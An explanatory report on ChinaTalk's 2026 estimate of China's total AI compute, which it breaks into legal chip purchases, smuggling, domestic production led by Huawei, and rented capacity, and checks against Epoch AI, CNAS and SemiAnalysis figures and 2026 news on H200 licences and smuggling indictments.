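# ChinaTalk's 2026 estimate of China's total AI compute

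## What did ChinaTalk estimate, and in what unit?

AI compute is the computing power of the specialised chips used to train and run AI models. Estimates of how much China has are rough, because Chinese companies buy some chips legally, smuggle others, make their own and rent more in data centres abroad. In April 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk published two estimates on successive days. The first, Aqib Zakaria's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, counted chips from each of these sources. The second, Nick Corvino's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, inferred the number of chips from the work that Chinese AI systems do. Both arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (H100e), a unit that expresses every chip as a fraction or multiple of one Nvidia H100. The two men say they worked separately and compared numbers only after both had finished.

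ChinaTalk is also a podcast. Its founder and editor-in-chief, Jordan Schneider, was the guest on the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models. It's About Compute*.

ChinaTalk made the estimate to inform American policy. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, under rules that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. Judging whether the rules work requires some idea of how much compute China has obtained despite them. Zakaria argues that without a credible total, opinions about the controls and the size of the American lead rest on hunches. Corvino had particular decisions in mind, such as whether to tighten restrictions on Nvidia's H200 chip and whether to stop Chinese companies from renting chips through foreign cloud providers.

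In December 2025 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to suggest capping China's total AI compute at 10% of American capacity, as ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* recounts. A regulator would need estimates of both countries' total compute to apply that cap. Moolenaar's later bill, the SCALE Act, drops the cap and ties export limits to the performance of the best chips that China can make at scale.

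### Training, inference and the H100-equivalent

Developers use AI chips for training and inference. Training produces a model by processing large amounts of data and adjusting the model's stored values. Inference runs the finished model, for example when a chatbot answers a question or a video app ranks clips for a viewer. A training cluster typically runs at full capacity for weeks or months, then stands idle or switches to inference. Inference continues all day and slows at night. Both consist of very long sequences of multiplications and additions, so a chip's capacity for either can be measured by how many of these operations it can perform per second.

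Zakaria took his unit from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks chips, data centres and models. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, the conversion is:

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100)

"8-bit" means that each number in the calculation takes up eight binary digits. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process. Epoch AI counts only "dense" operations, which excludes the higher speeds that manufacturers quote for calculations that skip zeros. It chose 8-bit numbers because developers now use them widely for inference and, at the major laboratories, for training. It compares chips with the H100 because that was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. A different number format would rarely change the result much, since a chip's peak speed usually doubles when the length of the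 numbers halves. Epoch AI illustrates the conversion with Google's TPUv7, which performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them equal 2.3 million H100e.

For most chips Zakaria gives a number of units and a total in H100e, and dividing the second by the first recovers the conversion factor:

| Chip | Units | H100e | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 197,789 | 62,363 | 0.32 |
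| Nvidia H800 | 116,423 | 116,423 | 1.00 |
| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,352 | 223,658 | 0.15 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 201,798 | 0.34 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 498,971 | 0.77 |

Nvidia sold the A100 freely in China before the controls. It then designed the H800 and the H20 for the Chinese market to stay within successive sets of rules. The two Ascends are the main AI chips of Huawei, China's largest producer. Smuggled chips are at the high end of the scale, since smugglers have a strong incentive to carry the most powerful ones. Nvidia's B200, a popular item on the black market in 2025, counts for about 2.5.

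These factors agree with the quarterly sales table that Epoch AI compiled in January 2026. The only visible variation is in the factor for the Ascend 910B, which Epoch AI sets at 0.35 for 2024 and 0.34 for 2025 because it is unsure of the chip's average specification. For Zakaria's 600,000 units, the difference is a few thousand H100e.

An H100e figure is a poor guide to the number of physical chips. Zakaria counts about 4.4 million chips that China bought legally or made itself, but they amount to only 1.37 million H100e, an average of 0.31 each. China has more than twice as many H20s as Ascend 910Cs, yet the H20s contribute less than half as much to the total. H100e also measures only arithmetic, and Zakaria points out that the H20 may serve a model's users better than an H100 does because of its high memory bandwidth.

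### Four parts of the supply estimate

Zakaria's total is a sum of four separately estimated quantities. The figures below are his; the shares follow from them.

| Source of compute | H100e | 90% interval | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 463,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Foreign chips smuggled in | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | 16% |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | 32% |
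| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | 36% |
| Total | 2,845,000 | 1,800,000 to 4,800,000 | 100% |

The first three rows cover in-country compute, meaning chips physically in China, however they got there. They total 1.82 million H100e. Adding the fourth row, remote access, brings the total to the headline figure of 2.8 million (nearer 2.85 million before rounding). The headline figure is therefore an estimate of how much compute Chinese organisations can use. Quoting it as the amount of compute *in* China overstates Zakaria's estimate of that amount by more than half.

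Of the two totals, the in-country figure is the one to use when asking how many restricted chips have entered China. The total that includes rented chips is more relevant to what Chinese companies can build and run, and American export controls allowed such renting as of early 2026. Epoch AI uses different categories in its estimates of who owns the world's AI chips. It lists smuggled chips in China separately from those bought through official channels and does not measure rented compute. Comparing its figures with ChinaTalk's requires matching the categories first.

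The quality of the evidence also varies across the four parts. The figures for legal purchases and Chinese production, together 48% of the total, come largely from company reports and Epoch AI's estimates based on financial data. For smuggling and remote access, the other 52%, Zakaria had to rely on scattered reports and simulation. He calls remote access, his largest item, "the mother of all uncertainties".

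### What the ranges mean

Zakaria used Monte Carlo simulation to estimate smuggling in 2025 and remote access. This method suits quantities that depend on several uncertain inputs. The researcher gives each input a probability distribution, which is a range of possible values with a judgment of how likely each one is. A computer then picks a value at random from each distribution, calculates the resulting total, and repeats this many times (200,000 in Zakaria's smuggling model). The central estimate is the median, with half of the totals above it and half below.

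A 90% interval is the range that the estimator is 90% confident contains the true value. In a simulation, it normally runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the totals. For smuggling in 2025, Zakaria's median was 312,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 176,000 to 565,000.

Running the simulation more times does not make such an interval more trustworthy, because the random draws only reflect the distributions the researcher chose. For example, Zakaria's median for 2025 was initially 240,000 H100e. After news broke of an alleged plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China, he raised the lower bound for smuggling, and the median rose by 30%.

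Zakaria's 90% interval for the total supply is 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e. Its ends are close to the sums of the low ends and the high ends of the four component estimates, which makes it too wide if the four errors are unrelated. Yet Zakaria is less confident in his text than this interval implies, since its upper end is less than three times its lower end. He writes that the number is correct within a factor of ten and that he would be shocked if it were much more accurate than that.

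Corvino's range looks similar, at 1.9 to 5.6 million H100e, but it is a different kind of object. He estimated that China needs at least 558,000 H100e in place to do the AI work it does. To get from there to all the chips that China has acquired, he divided by the share of them at work at a given moment, which he calls whole-fleet utilisation:

558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million

Dividing 558,000 by a share of 30% gives 1.9 million, and dividing it by 10% gives 5.6 million. Corvino considers shares from 10% to 30% plausible, based on conversations and on figures that others commonly propose. The resulting range reflects only changes in this share, not any error in the 558,000, and he doesn't state a probability for it.

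ChinaTalk has not been consistent about the central figure either. Corvino quotes Zakaria's supply estimate as about 2.7 million, but Zakaria's article gives 2.8 million throughout. The lower number may come from an earlier draft, because the four parts add up to 2.77 million with the old smuggling median of 240,000. Later in April, ChinaTalk's article on chip quality said the two methods had converged on "roughly 2.5 to 2.8 million". It did not explain the 2.5, and neither of the original articles has a central estimate that low. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty of either method. The 2.5 to 2.8 million range is much narrower than the ranges Zakaria and Corvino published, so it is not a confidence interval.

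### A seventh of the world's total

Zakaria compared his result with Epoch AI's estimate that the leading chip designers had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide. He concluded that China has access to "about an eighth" of the world's compute, and further on says "more than an eighth". His figures give a share of 14%, or one seventh. Chips physically in China would make up about 9%. An eighth of 20 million is 2.5 million, the unexplained lower figure in the later article, though ChinaTalk doesn't connect the two.

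The Chinese and world totals cover slightly different chips. Epoch AI's database includes Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, while Zakaria also counts about 204,000 H100e from smaller Chinese makers such as Alibaba's chip unit T-Head. Adding these to the world total barely changes China's share. Both totals count chips sold, including those not yet installed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives 20 million as the cumulative total at the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were in operation if installation takes three months. Dividing ChinaTalk's 2.8 million by the 16 million would overstate China's share, since some of the Chinese chips were presumably waiting for installation too.

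The same Epoch AI article compares China's total with the compute available to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, which was about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025. By Zakaria's count, all the AI chips physically in China added up to only slightly more than that. With rented chips included, the Chinese total was about 1.7 times OpenAI's.

ChinaTalk published its supply estimate in April 2026, but it describes the stock of chips around the end of 2025. Zakaria's unit counts for the two Huawei chips equal the sum of Epoch AI's quarterly entries from the start of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. His smuggling figures stop at the end of 2025, and some of his numbers for smaller Chinese makers date from mid-2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a running list of the group's work, the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.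 By late 2026 the 20 million was therefore well out of date as a world total, and dividing the 2.8 million by a newer world total would give a share that mixes figures from different years.

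## How many AI chips has China bought legally or made itself?

Each time the US tightened its export rules, Nvidia could no longer sell one of its chips in China and designed another that met the new limits. The chips China bought legally therefore changed with the rules.

### Foreign chips sold within the rules

Nvidia launched the A100 in 2020 and could sell it in China until October 2022, when BIS issued its first controls on AI chips. According to ChinaTalk, BIS based those controls on arithmetic speed and network bandwidth, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia kept the arithmetic speed of the A100 and H100 almost unchanged, slowed the network links, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. BIS barred both in October 2023 and set much stricter limits on arithmetic speed. Nvidia then designed the much slower H20 and sold it in China until April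 2025. AMD, an American rival, made the MI308X to comply with the same rules but sold far fewer.

| Chip | Maker | Period of legal sale | Units | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Nvidia | Until October 2022 | 197,789 | 62,363 |
| MI250X | AMD | Until October 2022 | 3,000 | 582 |
| A800 | Nvidia | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,077 | 38,175 |
| H800 | Nvidia | October 2022 to October 2023 | 116,423 | 116,423 |
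| H20 | Nvidia | After October 2023, until April 2025 | 1,495,352 | 223,658 |
| MI308X | AMD | After October 2023 | 32,500 | 21,523 |
| Total | | | 1,966,141 | 462,724 |

These figures are Epoch AI's central estimates, so their last digits aren't meaningful and the proportions are more useful. The H20 makes up three quarters of the units and just under half of the compute. The A800 and H800 make up 12% of the units and a third of the compute. China bought all of them in the one year when export rules restricted chips' networking speed but barely limited their computing speed.

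Zakaria trusts this part of his count more than any other. The sellers are public companies, and their filings show roughly how much they sell to China. He has to estimate China's share of worldwide sales for the A100 and MI250X, but not for the A800, H800 and H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Uncertainty about the A100 accounts for most of the 90% interval, which runs from 395,000 to 570,000 H100e. The upper end is 107,000 H100e above the central figure. That is more than all the A100s in the table contribute, so the interval allows for China having bought about twice as many A100s as the table lists.

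A few details could still change the total. Zakaria calls the MI308X AMD's equivalent of the H20, yet he counts each MI308X as 0.66 H100e and each H20 as 0.15. If the two chips are equivalent, the total is about 17,000 H100e too high. The H20 count may be too low, because Washington softened its position later in 2025. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a September 2025 report for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues expected Nvidia to receive a licence and sell several hundred thousand H20s from stock. Every 100,000 of them would add 15,000 H100e. Zakaria also left out orders for Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, which were still waiting for regulators when he wrote.

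### Chips from Chinese makers

Huawei dominates the domestic part of the count. Its two Ascend chips supply 77% of the compute, and the 910C alone supplies 55%.

| Maker | Units | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei, Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 498,971 |
| Huawei, Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 201,798 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 470,000 | 70,500 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,030 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,560 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 200,000 | 25,800 |
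| Enflame | 80,000 | 15,000 |
| Iluvatar | 53,000 | 9,600 |
| MetaX | 25,000 | 6,075 |
| Moore Threads | 25,000 | 3,750 |
| Biren | 12,000 | 2,304 |
| Total | 2,445,000 | 904,388 |

Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. Their total of 1.31 million is only 5% more than Zakaria's 1.25 million. The two estimates may share sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

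Zakaria's interval for the domestic total runs from 560,000 to 1.1 million H100e, extending much further below the central figure than above it. He attributes its width mainly to uncertainty about how many H100s each chip is equivalent to, especially for Huawei's chips, and only partly to uncertainty about the number of chips.

The sales figures for the smallest makers are out of date. Iluvatar's figure ends at 30 June 2025, and those for Moore Threads and Enflame end at about the same time. This matters little, because the five smallest makers together contribute only 4% of the compute. Doubling their sales would add about 37,000 H100e. Zakaria omitted Tsingmicro and Sunrise, which have each shipped at least 10,000 chips, because he could find no specifications for their chips.

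The estimate makes two other simplifications for both foreign and Chinese chips. It counts every chip ever sold without subtracting any that have burnt out, though A100s from 2020 were more than five years old by the end of 2025. It also uses each manufacturer's stated peak speed without adjustment. Zakaria is more doubtful of the speeds stated for Chinese chips, because independent testers had not yet measured Huawei's hardware and software. One reason for doubt, according to Epoch AI's September 2026 study of Huawei, is that the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia.

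Zakaria's label for this category, "homegrown", refers to who designed the chips, not where their parts came from. According to a teardown cited by Epoch AI, Huawei's Ascend 910C contained processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic) from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that also manufactures Nvidia's chips, and memory from the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix. The number of Ascends Huawei has shipped so far therefore doesn't show how many it can make once those foreign parts run out.

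### Factories, dies and memory

Huawei's Chinese supplier of dies is SMIC, the country's leading contract chipmaker. American controls prevent China from getting the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. SMIC has to use older machines and print the finest layers in several passes, which is slow and expensive. Its best mass-production process, in the 7-nanometre class, fits 113 million transistors onto a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI doesn't expect SMIC to get beyond the equivalent of 5 nanometres this decade.

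Defects are a further handicap, and they hurt large dies most. If defects fall evenly across the silicon, the share of working dies shrinks exponentially as the dies get bigger. Epoch AI illustrates this with a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres. Suppose that 70% of those work. For a die of area A, the working share is then:

0.70^(A ÷ 137)

Only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. The same formula gives 18% for each of the 910C's two dies, which are about 665 square millimetres, and 35% for the 400-square-millimetre dies of Huawei's 2026 chip, the Ascend 950. The 70% is an assumption, so these figures are illustrations and not SMIC's actual results, but they show why Huawei would choose smaller dies, as Epoch AI thinks it did.

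Huawei avoided the problem for two years by getting dies from TSMC. Epoch AI says Huawei bought about $500 million worth of 7-nanometre wafers, the discs that manufacturers cut into dies, through a company called Sophgo. Patel and colleagues count more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC and call the trade a violation of export controls. The 1.25 million Ascends in Zakaria's count needed at most 2.5 million dies, at two per chip, before losses in assembly. SMIC also made some of the dies, but TSMC's would have been enough for most of the Ascends that ChinaTalk counts as Chinese production.

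Memory is the tighter limit. An AI chip spends much of its time waiting for data, so designers surround the processor with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies wired very densely to the processor. BIS announced controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of that month. Patel and colleagues count 7 million stacks that Samsung shipped to China between those dates. Including earlier deliveries and those from other suppliers, China accumulated 13 million stacks. A 910C uses eight, so this is enough for about 1.6 million chips.

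China's own HBM comes mainly from the memory maker CXMT, which had barely begun production at the start of 2026. Patel and colleagues expected it to make about 2 million stacks that year, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. They saw no comparable shortage of dies. They forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and that a single-digit percentage of its capacity would yield more than a million Ascend dies. With enough HBM for every die China's factories could produce, Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026. On this view, controls on memory are the main limit on Huawei's output, and better lithography would change little in the short run.

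Epoch AI agrees that HBM is the current bottleneck but is less optimistic about what will happen once HBM supply improves. It argues that by 2028 the weak performance of each chip will increasingly limit Huawei, and that if Huawei adds more computing power per gigabyte of memory, SMIC's wafer output could become the bottleneck.

### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI estimated Huawei's 2026 production by working out how many chips each source of memory could support:

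| Chip | Source of memory | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that is not HBM, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM left over from 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in during 2026 | 80,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 |

The second row shows how the method works. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million. Production in late 2024 and 2025 used about 7.6 million, including the fifth lost in assembly. The remaining 2.8 million are enough for 280,000 chips, at eight stacks per chip and with the same loss. Epoch AI adds 150,000 chips because smuggled HBM probably left enough of the stockpile unused in 2025 to make that many more.

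The figures in the table are not equally reliable. The 750,000 figure comes from a press report about Huawei's plans. The smuggling figure is based on unexplained jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, and Epoch AI asks readers to treat it as a scenario. The scenario's total matches a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends, but half of that total also comes from a report of Huawei's plans, so the match is weaker evidence than it seems.

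The 1.5 million chips are equivalent to 880,000 H100e. Each Ascend 950 counts as about half an H100, based on 8-bit operations per second, which is less than a 910C counts for. The 910C cannot calculate in Epoch AI's preferred 8-bit format, so Epoch AI compares it with the H100 at 16 bits. At these conversion factors, Huawei's compute output therefore rises by less than 60% from 2025 to 2026, while the number of chips it makes rises by nearly 90%.

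Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, worth 23 million H100e. Huawei would make a quarter as many chips as Nvidia but less than 4% as much compute. At the extremes of Epoch AI's intervals, its compute would reach 6% of Nvidia's. But Huawei's 880,000 H100e is large relative to ChinaTalk's estimate, since it nearly equals the 904,000 that Zakaria counted for all Chinese chipmakers over all previous years.

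Without foreign memory or the slower substitute, Huawei would do much worse. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei and pairs each gigabyte with 2.7 times as much compute, which together put it ahead by a factor of about 200. By 2028 the memory ratio falls to 11 as CXMT expands, but the ratio of compute per gigabyte rises to 9 because Nvidia's chips improve faster. Nvidia is still ahead by a factor of about 100, with Huawei making around 1 million H100e a year. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese makers supplied to it, which Epoch AI considers implausible, it would reach about 11% of Nvidia's 2028 output.

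### The H200 licences

While Huawei looked for memory, the US government reopened part of the Chinese market to Nvidia. President Trump said in 2025, after a summit with Xi Jinping, that he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. A Reuters story, republished by Ya Libnan as *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), describes the terms. From January 2026, American officials reviewed applications one by one, subject to security conditions. The chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, passed through the United States before going to China so that the government could collect a 25% tariff. American officials approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

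By Zakaria's figures, an H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so it adds as much to the total as six or seven H20s. Large deliveries would have raised his estimate considerably, but they did not arrive, mainly because the Chinese government held them back to reduce dependence on American technology. When the first H200s did reach ByteDance and Tencent, most licensed chips still had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

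About 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong by early November, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The stored chips would equal roughly 600,000 H100e, more than all the foreign chips in Zakaria's legal count. Updating that count would require deciding whether chips stored in Hong Kong are in China.

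On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper-generation chips to China, a generation that includes the H200. It had sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia left such sales out of its forecast for the next quarter, as *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) also reported.

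The $2.4 billion in revenue is hard to reconcile with the stockpile of 600,000 chips. If it had covered all of them, each would have cost $4,000, about a tenth of the price that Epoch AI gives for Nvidia's newer B300. Either Nvidia sold most of the chips in other quarters, or it had not yet booked the sales, or the anonymous sources overstated how many there were.

The day before Kress spoke, the US government issued rules barring advanced American chips from foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers remotely, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Those rules affect rented compute, not the legal purchases described here.

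### What reached China in the first half of 2026

Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI accelerators in China from January to June, 44% fewer than a year earlier, according to a report by the market research firm IDC that was seen by Reuters and summarised in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000. T-Head had 7% of the market, Cambricon 5%, Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%. AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), an investor's note on the same report, puts the total at 2.008 million, and Nvidia's shipments and share imply nearly the same figure. Huawei and those four makers together shipped about 940,000 chips in six months, compared with Zakaria's count of 2.4 million Chinese chips across all years.

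Huawei shipped 572,000 chips in the first half of 2026, about twice the 250,000 to 300,000 Ascends that Patel and colleagues thought Chinese HBM would support in the whole year. They had assumed that stocks of foreign HBM would run out by the end of 2025, and they considered slower memory unsuitable for large-scale use. Huawei used slower memory anyway, in a chip for the stage of inference that least needs fast memory. To reach Epoch AI's forecast of 1.5 million for the year, Huawei would have to ship over 900,000 in the second half, which is possible only if it expands quickly.

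Nobody outside IDC seems to know which chips make up Nvidia's 678,000. IDC did not name the models or say whether they include the B200 and B300, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell in China, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), a Chinese news site's account of the report. AdValorem nevertheless states that the figure excludes both. The H200 can make up only a small part of the total, since only several lots of about 10,000 had got through even by November. Nvidia had stopped selling the H20 in April 2025, and any later licensed sales came from limited stock.

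The most likely remaining candidates are graphics cards. The *Financial Times* found that Chinese technology companies have bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards to use for AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year*. These cards comply with the export rules. It is unclear whether IDC counts them as data-centre accelerators, but its figures for the previous year suggest that it counts something besides the H20. A 44% fall to 678,000 implies that IDC counted 1.2 million Nvidia chips in the first half of 2025. That would equal four fifths of all the H20s in Zakaria's count, although Nvidia sold the H20 for only four of those six months.

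Zakaria's list contains no graphics cards, so it probably misses some compute here. In October, Stan (2026) reported in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500 workstation cards for about $35 billion, though Nvidia might fill only 5% to 10% of the orders. By November, the orders had reached $70 billion and the share Nvidia could deliver had fallen to 1%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*. At the October price per card, 1% of the orders is about 60,000 cards.

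Converting IDC's market shares into shares of compute requires knowing the chip models. The table below shows how much compute Nvidia's 678,000 units would provide if they were all the same model. For Huawei's 572,000 units, it assumes 0.59 H100e per chip, the average in Epoch AI's 2026 estimate, which gives about 336,000 H100e.

| If all of Nvidia's units were | H100e per chip | Nvidia's H100e | Nvidia's share of the two firms' compute |
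|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 0.15 | 102,000 | 23% |
| Workstation cards like the RTX Pro 6000 | 0.5 | 339,000 | 50% |
| H200 | 1.0 | 678,000 | 67% |
| B200 | 2.5 | 1,695,000 | 83% |

Nvidia accounts for 54% of the two firms' unit shipments in every row. The true mixture is probably closer to the first two rows than to the last two. If so, Huawei supplied at least as much new compute to China as Nvidia's recorded shipments did. A small number of smuggled B200s could reverse that, because each provides about as much compute as four average Ascends. Market share is also a poor measure of how developers use the chips. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reports that Chinese makers had more than half of the market by July, but Chinese developers still relied on Nvidia to train their most advanced models.

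## How many AI chips were smuggled into China?

In Nvidia's accounts, a smuggled chip looks like an ordinary sale to a buyer outside China. Researchers therefore have to infer the number of smuggled chips from the cases that come to light. They can scale up from those cases:

smuggled chips = chips in known cases ÷ share of smuggling that comes to light

Or they can start from the black market inside China:

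smuggled chips = number of sellers × chips sold per seller

Most of the uncertainty comes from guesses about two numbers that nobody has measured. One formula uses the share of smuggling that becomes known, and the other uses the average seller's sales.

Grunewald and Fist (2025) describe a typical smuggling route in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. A company in eastern China ordered about 2,400 H100s for $120 million through a broker in Malaysia. The broker helped it set up a Malaysian shell company and rented space in a local data centre, so that Nvidia's inspectors would find the chips there. Some weeks later the chips went on to China. A sale like this can leave evidence abroad, where chips are missing from a data centre, and in China, where sellers advertise or talk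 to journalists.

### The CNAS estimate for 2024

In October 2023, CNAS (2023) estimated that smugglers could bring thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year into China if they tried. Its median estimate for 2024 was 12,500 chips. By June 2025, after a series of newspaper investigations, Grunewald and Fist had raised their median estimate for 2024 to about 140,000.

Most of that number comes from the second formula. The *Wall Street Journal* had found about 70 sellers advertising banned Nvidia chips online and verified 25 of them. Grunewald and Fist thought the true number of sellers could be half or double the 70 found, and used a range of 38 to 150. They assumed each seller sold 17 to 1,000 chips a month, or 204 to 12,000 a year. The geometric means of these ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips per seller a year, which gives 120,000 chips a year.

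They added a second route, in which smugglers run a real cloud company in South or Southeast Asia and send some of its chips to China. They assumed one to ten such companies, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40% to 99% of them. They gave a 75% chance that smugglers used only the small sellers, a 20% chance that they used both routes, and a 5% chance that the whole framework was wrong. The simulation produced a median of about 140,000 chips and a 90% interval from roughly 17,000 to 780,000.

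The least certain input is the number of chips each seller sold per year. Grunewald and Fist's highest figure for this is almost 60 times their lowest, compared with a factor of four for the number of sellers. The news reports they collected implied an average of about 200 chips per seller per year, at the bottom of their range. With 70 sellers, that would be 14,000 chips a year, close to the 2023 forecast. They estimated higher sales because journalists had documented single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and because the largest smugglers may avoid publicity.

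As a rough check, Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 57 listings for servers and 75 for individual chips. Sellers who stated their stock had an average of about 1,200 chips in the server listings and 400 in the chip listings. Applying those averages to all the listings gives a total of nearly 100,000 chips. But some of the listings were probably fake, and large deals rarely go through public marketplaces. Grunewald and Fist also warn that they probably underestimated the difficulties of smuggling because they focused on how it could succeed.

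### ChinaTalk's 452,000

Zakaria used the CNAS figure for 2024 and ran his own simulation for 2025. He expected smuggling to have grown because Nvidia was by then shipping its more powerful Blackwell chips, which include the B200 and B300, and Chinese buyers had lost legal access to the H20. The *Financial Times* had also reported that smugglers brought in at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips in one quarter of 2025.

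| Year | Origin of the figure | H100e | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS | 140,000 | 17,500 to 780,000 |
| 2025 | Zakaria's simulation | 312,000 | 176,000 to 565,000 |
| Total | | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |

For 2024, ChinaTalk mistakenly entered Grunewald and Fist's CNAS estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips as 140,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), reasoning that smugglers would carry H100s and H200s. But the CNAS model includes many A100s, each worth about a third of an H100. Epoch AI converts the CNAS estimate to 103,000 H100e. Using that figure would lower ChinaTalk's total by 8%, to 415,000 H100e.

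His interval for total smuggling is probably too wide because he added the low ends together and the high ends together, as he did for China's whole supply.

The Supermicro case had a larger effect than either of these points. US prosecutors unsealed the indictment in March 2026. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a co-founder of the server maker, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker worked through a company in Southeast Asia that bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025 alone. The defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas to deceive inspectors. The real servers contained H200 and B200 chips, according to Fortune (2026).

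Epoch AI estimates that $2.5 billion would buy about 80,000 such chips, equal to 141,000 H100e. This one alleged scheme could have moved more compute than CNAS's central estimate for all smuggling in 2024. Zakaria raised the 2025 median from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e in response to news of the scheme.

An estimate of smuggled chips should already allow for undiscovered schemes. When investigators expose one, its chips move from the hidden part of the total to the known part, so the total should rise only if the scheme is larger than expected. The 30% jump suggests that Zakaria's earlier inputs allowed too little for a scheme of this size. Another large indictment could change his result again, and he concedes that any new data point can "wildly alter the estimate".

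### Epoch AI's count of known cases

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale*, published on 29 April 2026, presents a more detailed model. It uses both formulas, one for chips leaving legal supply chains (diversion) and one for chips on sale in China (resale). The two results should roughly agree, because smugglers must both divert a chip and deliver it to a buyer.

For diversion, Epoch AI listed the publicly alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed:

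| Alleged case | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Aperia | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Li Ming | 5,600 | 5,600 |
| Eight smaller cases | 13,000 | 13,000 |
| Total, as Epoch AI gives it | 157,000 | 282,000 |

Supermicro and Megaspeed account for about 90% of the estimated smuggled compute. Megaspeed is a Singaporean cloud company with data centres in Malaysia. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia's catalogue of Megaspeed's sites listed about 86,000. The absence of the other 50,000 from the catalogue is weaker evidence of smuggling than a trail leading to China would be.

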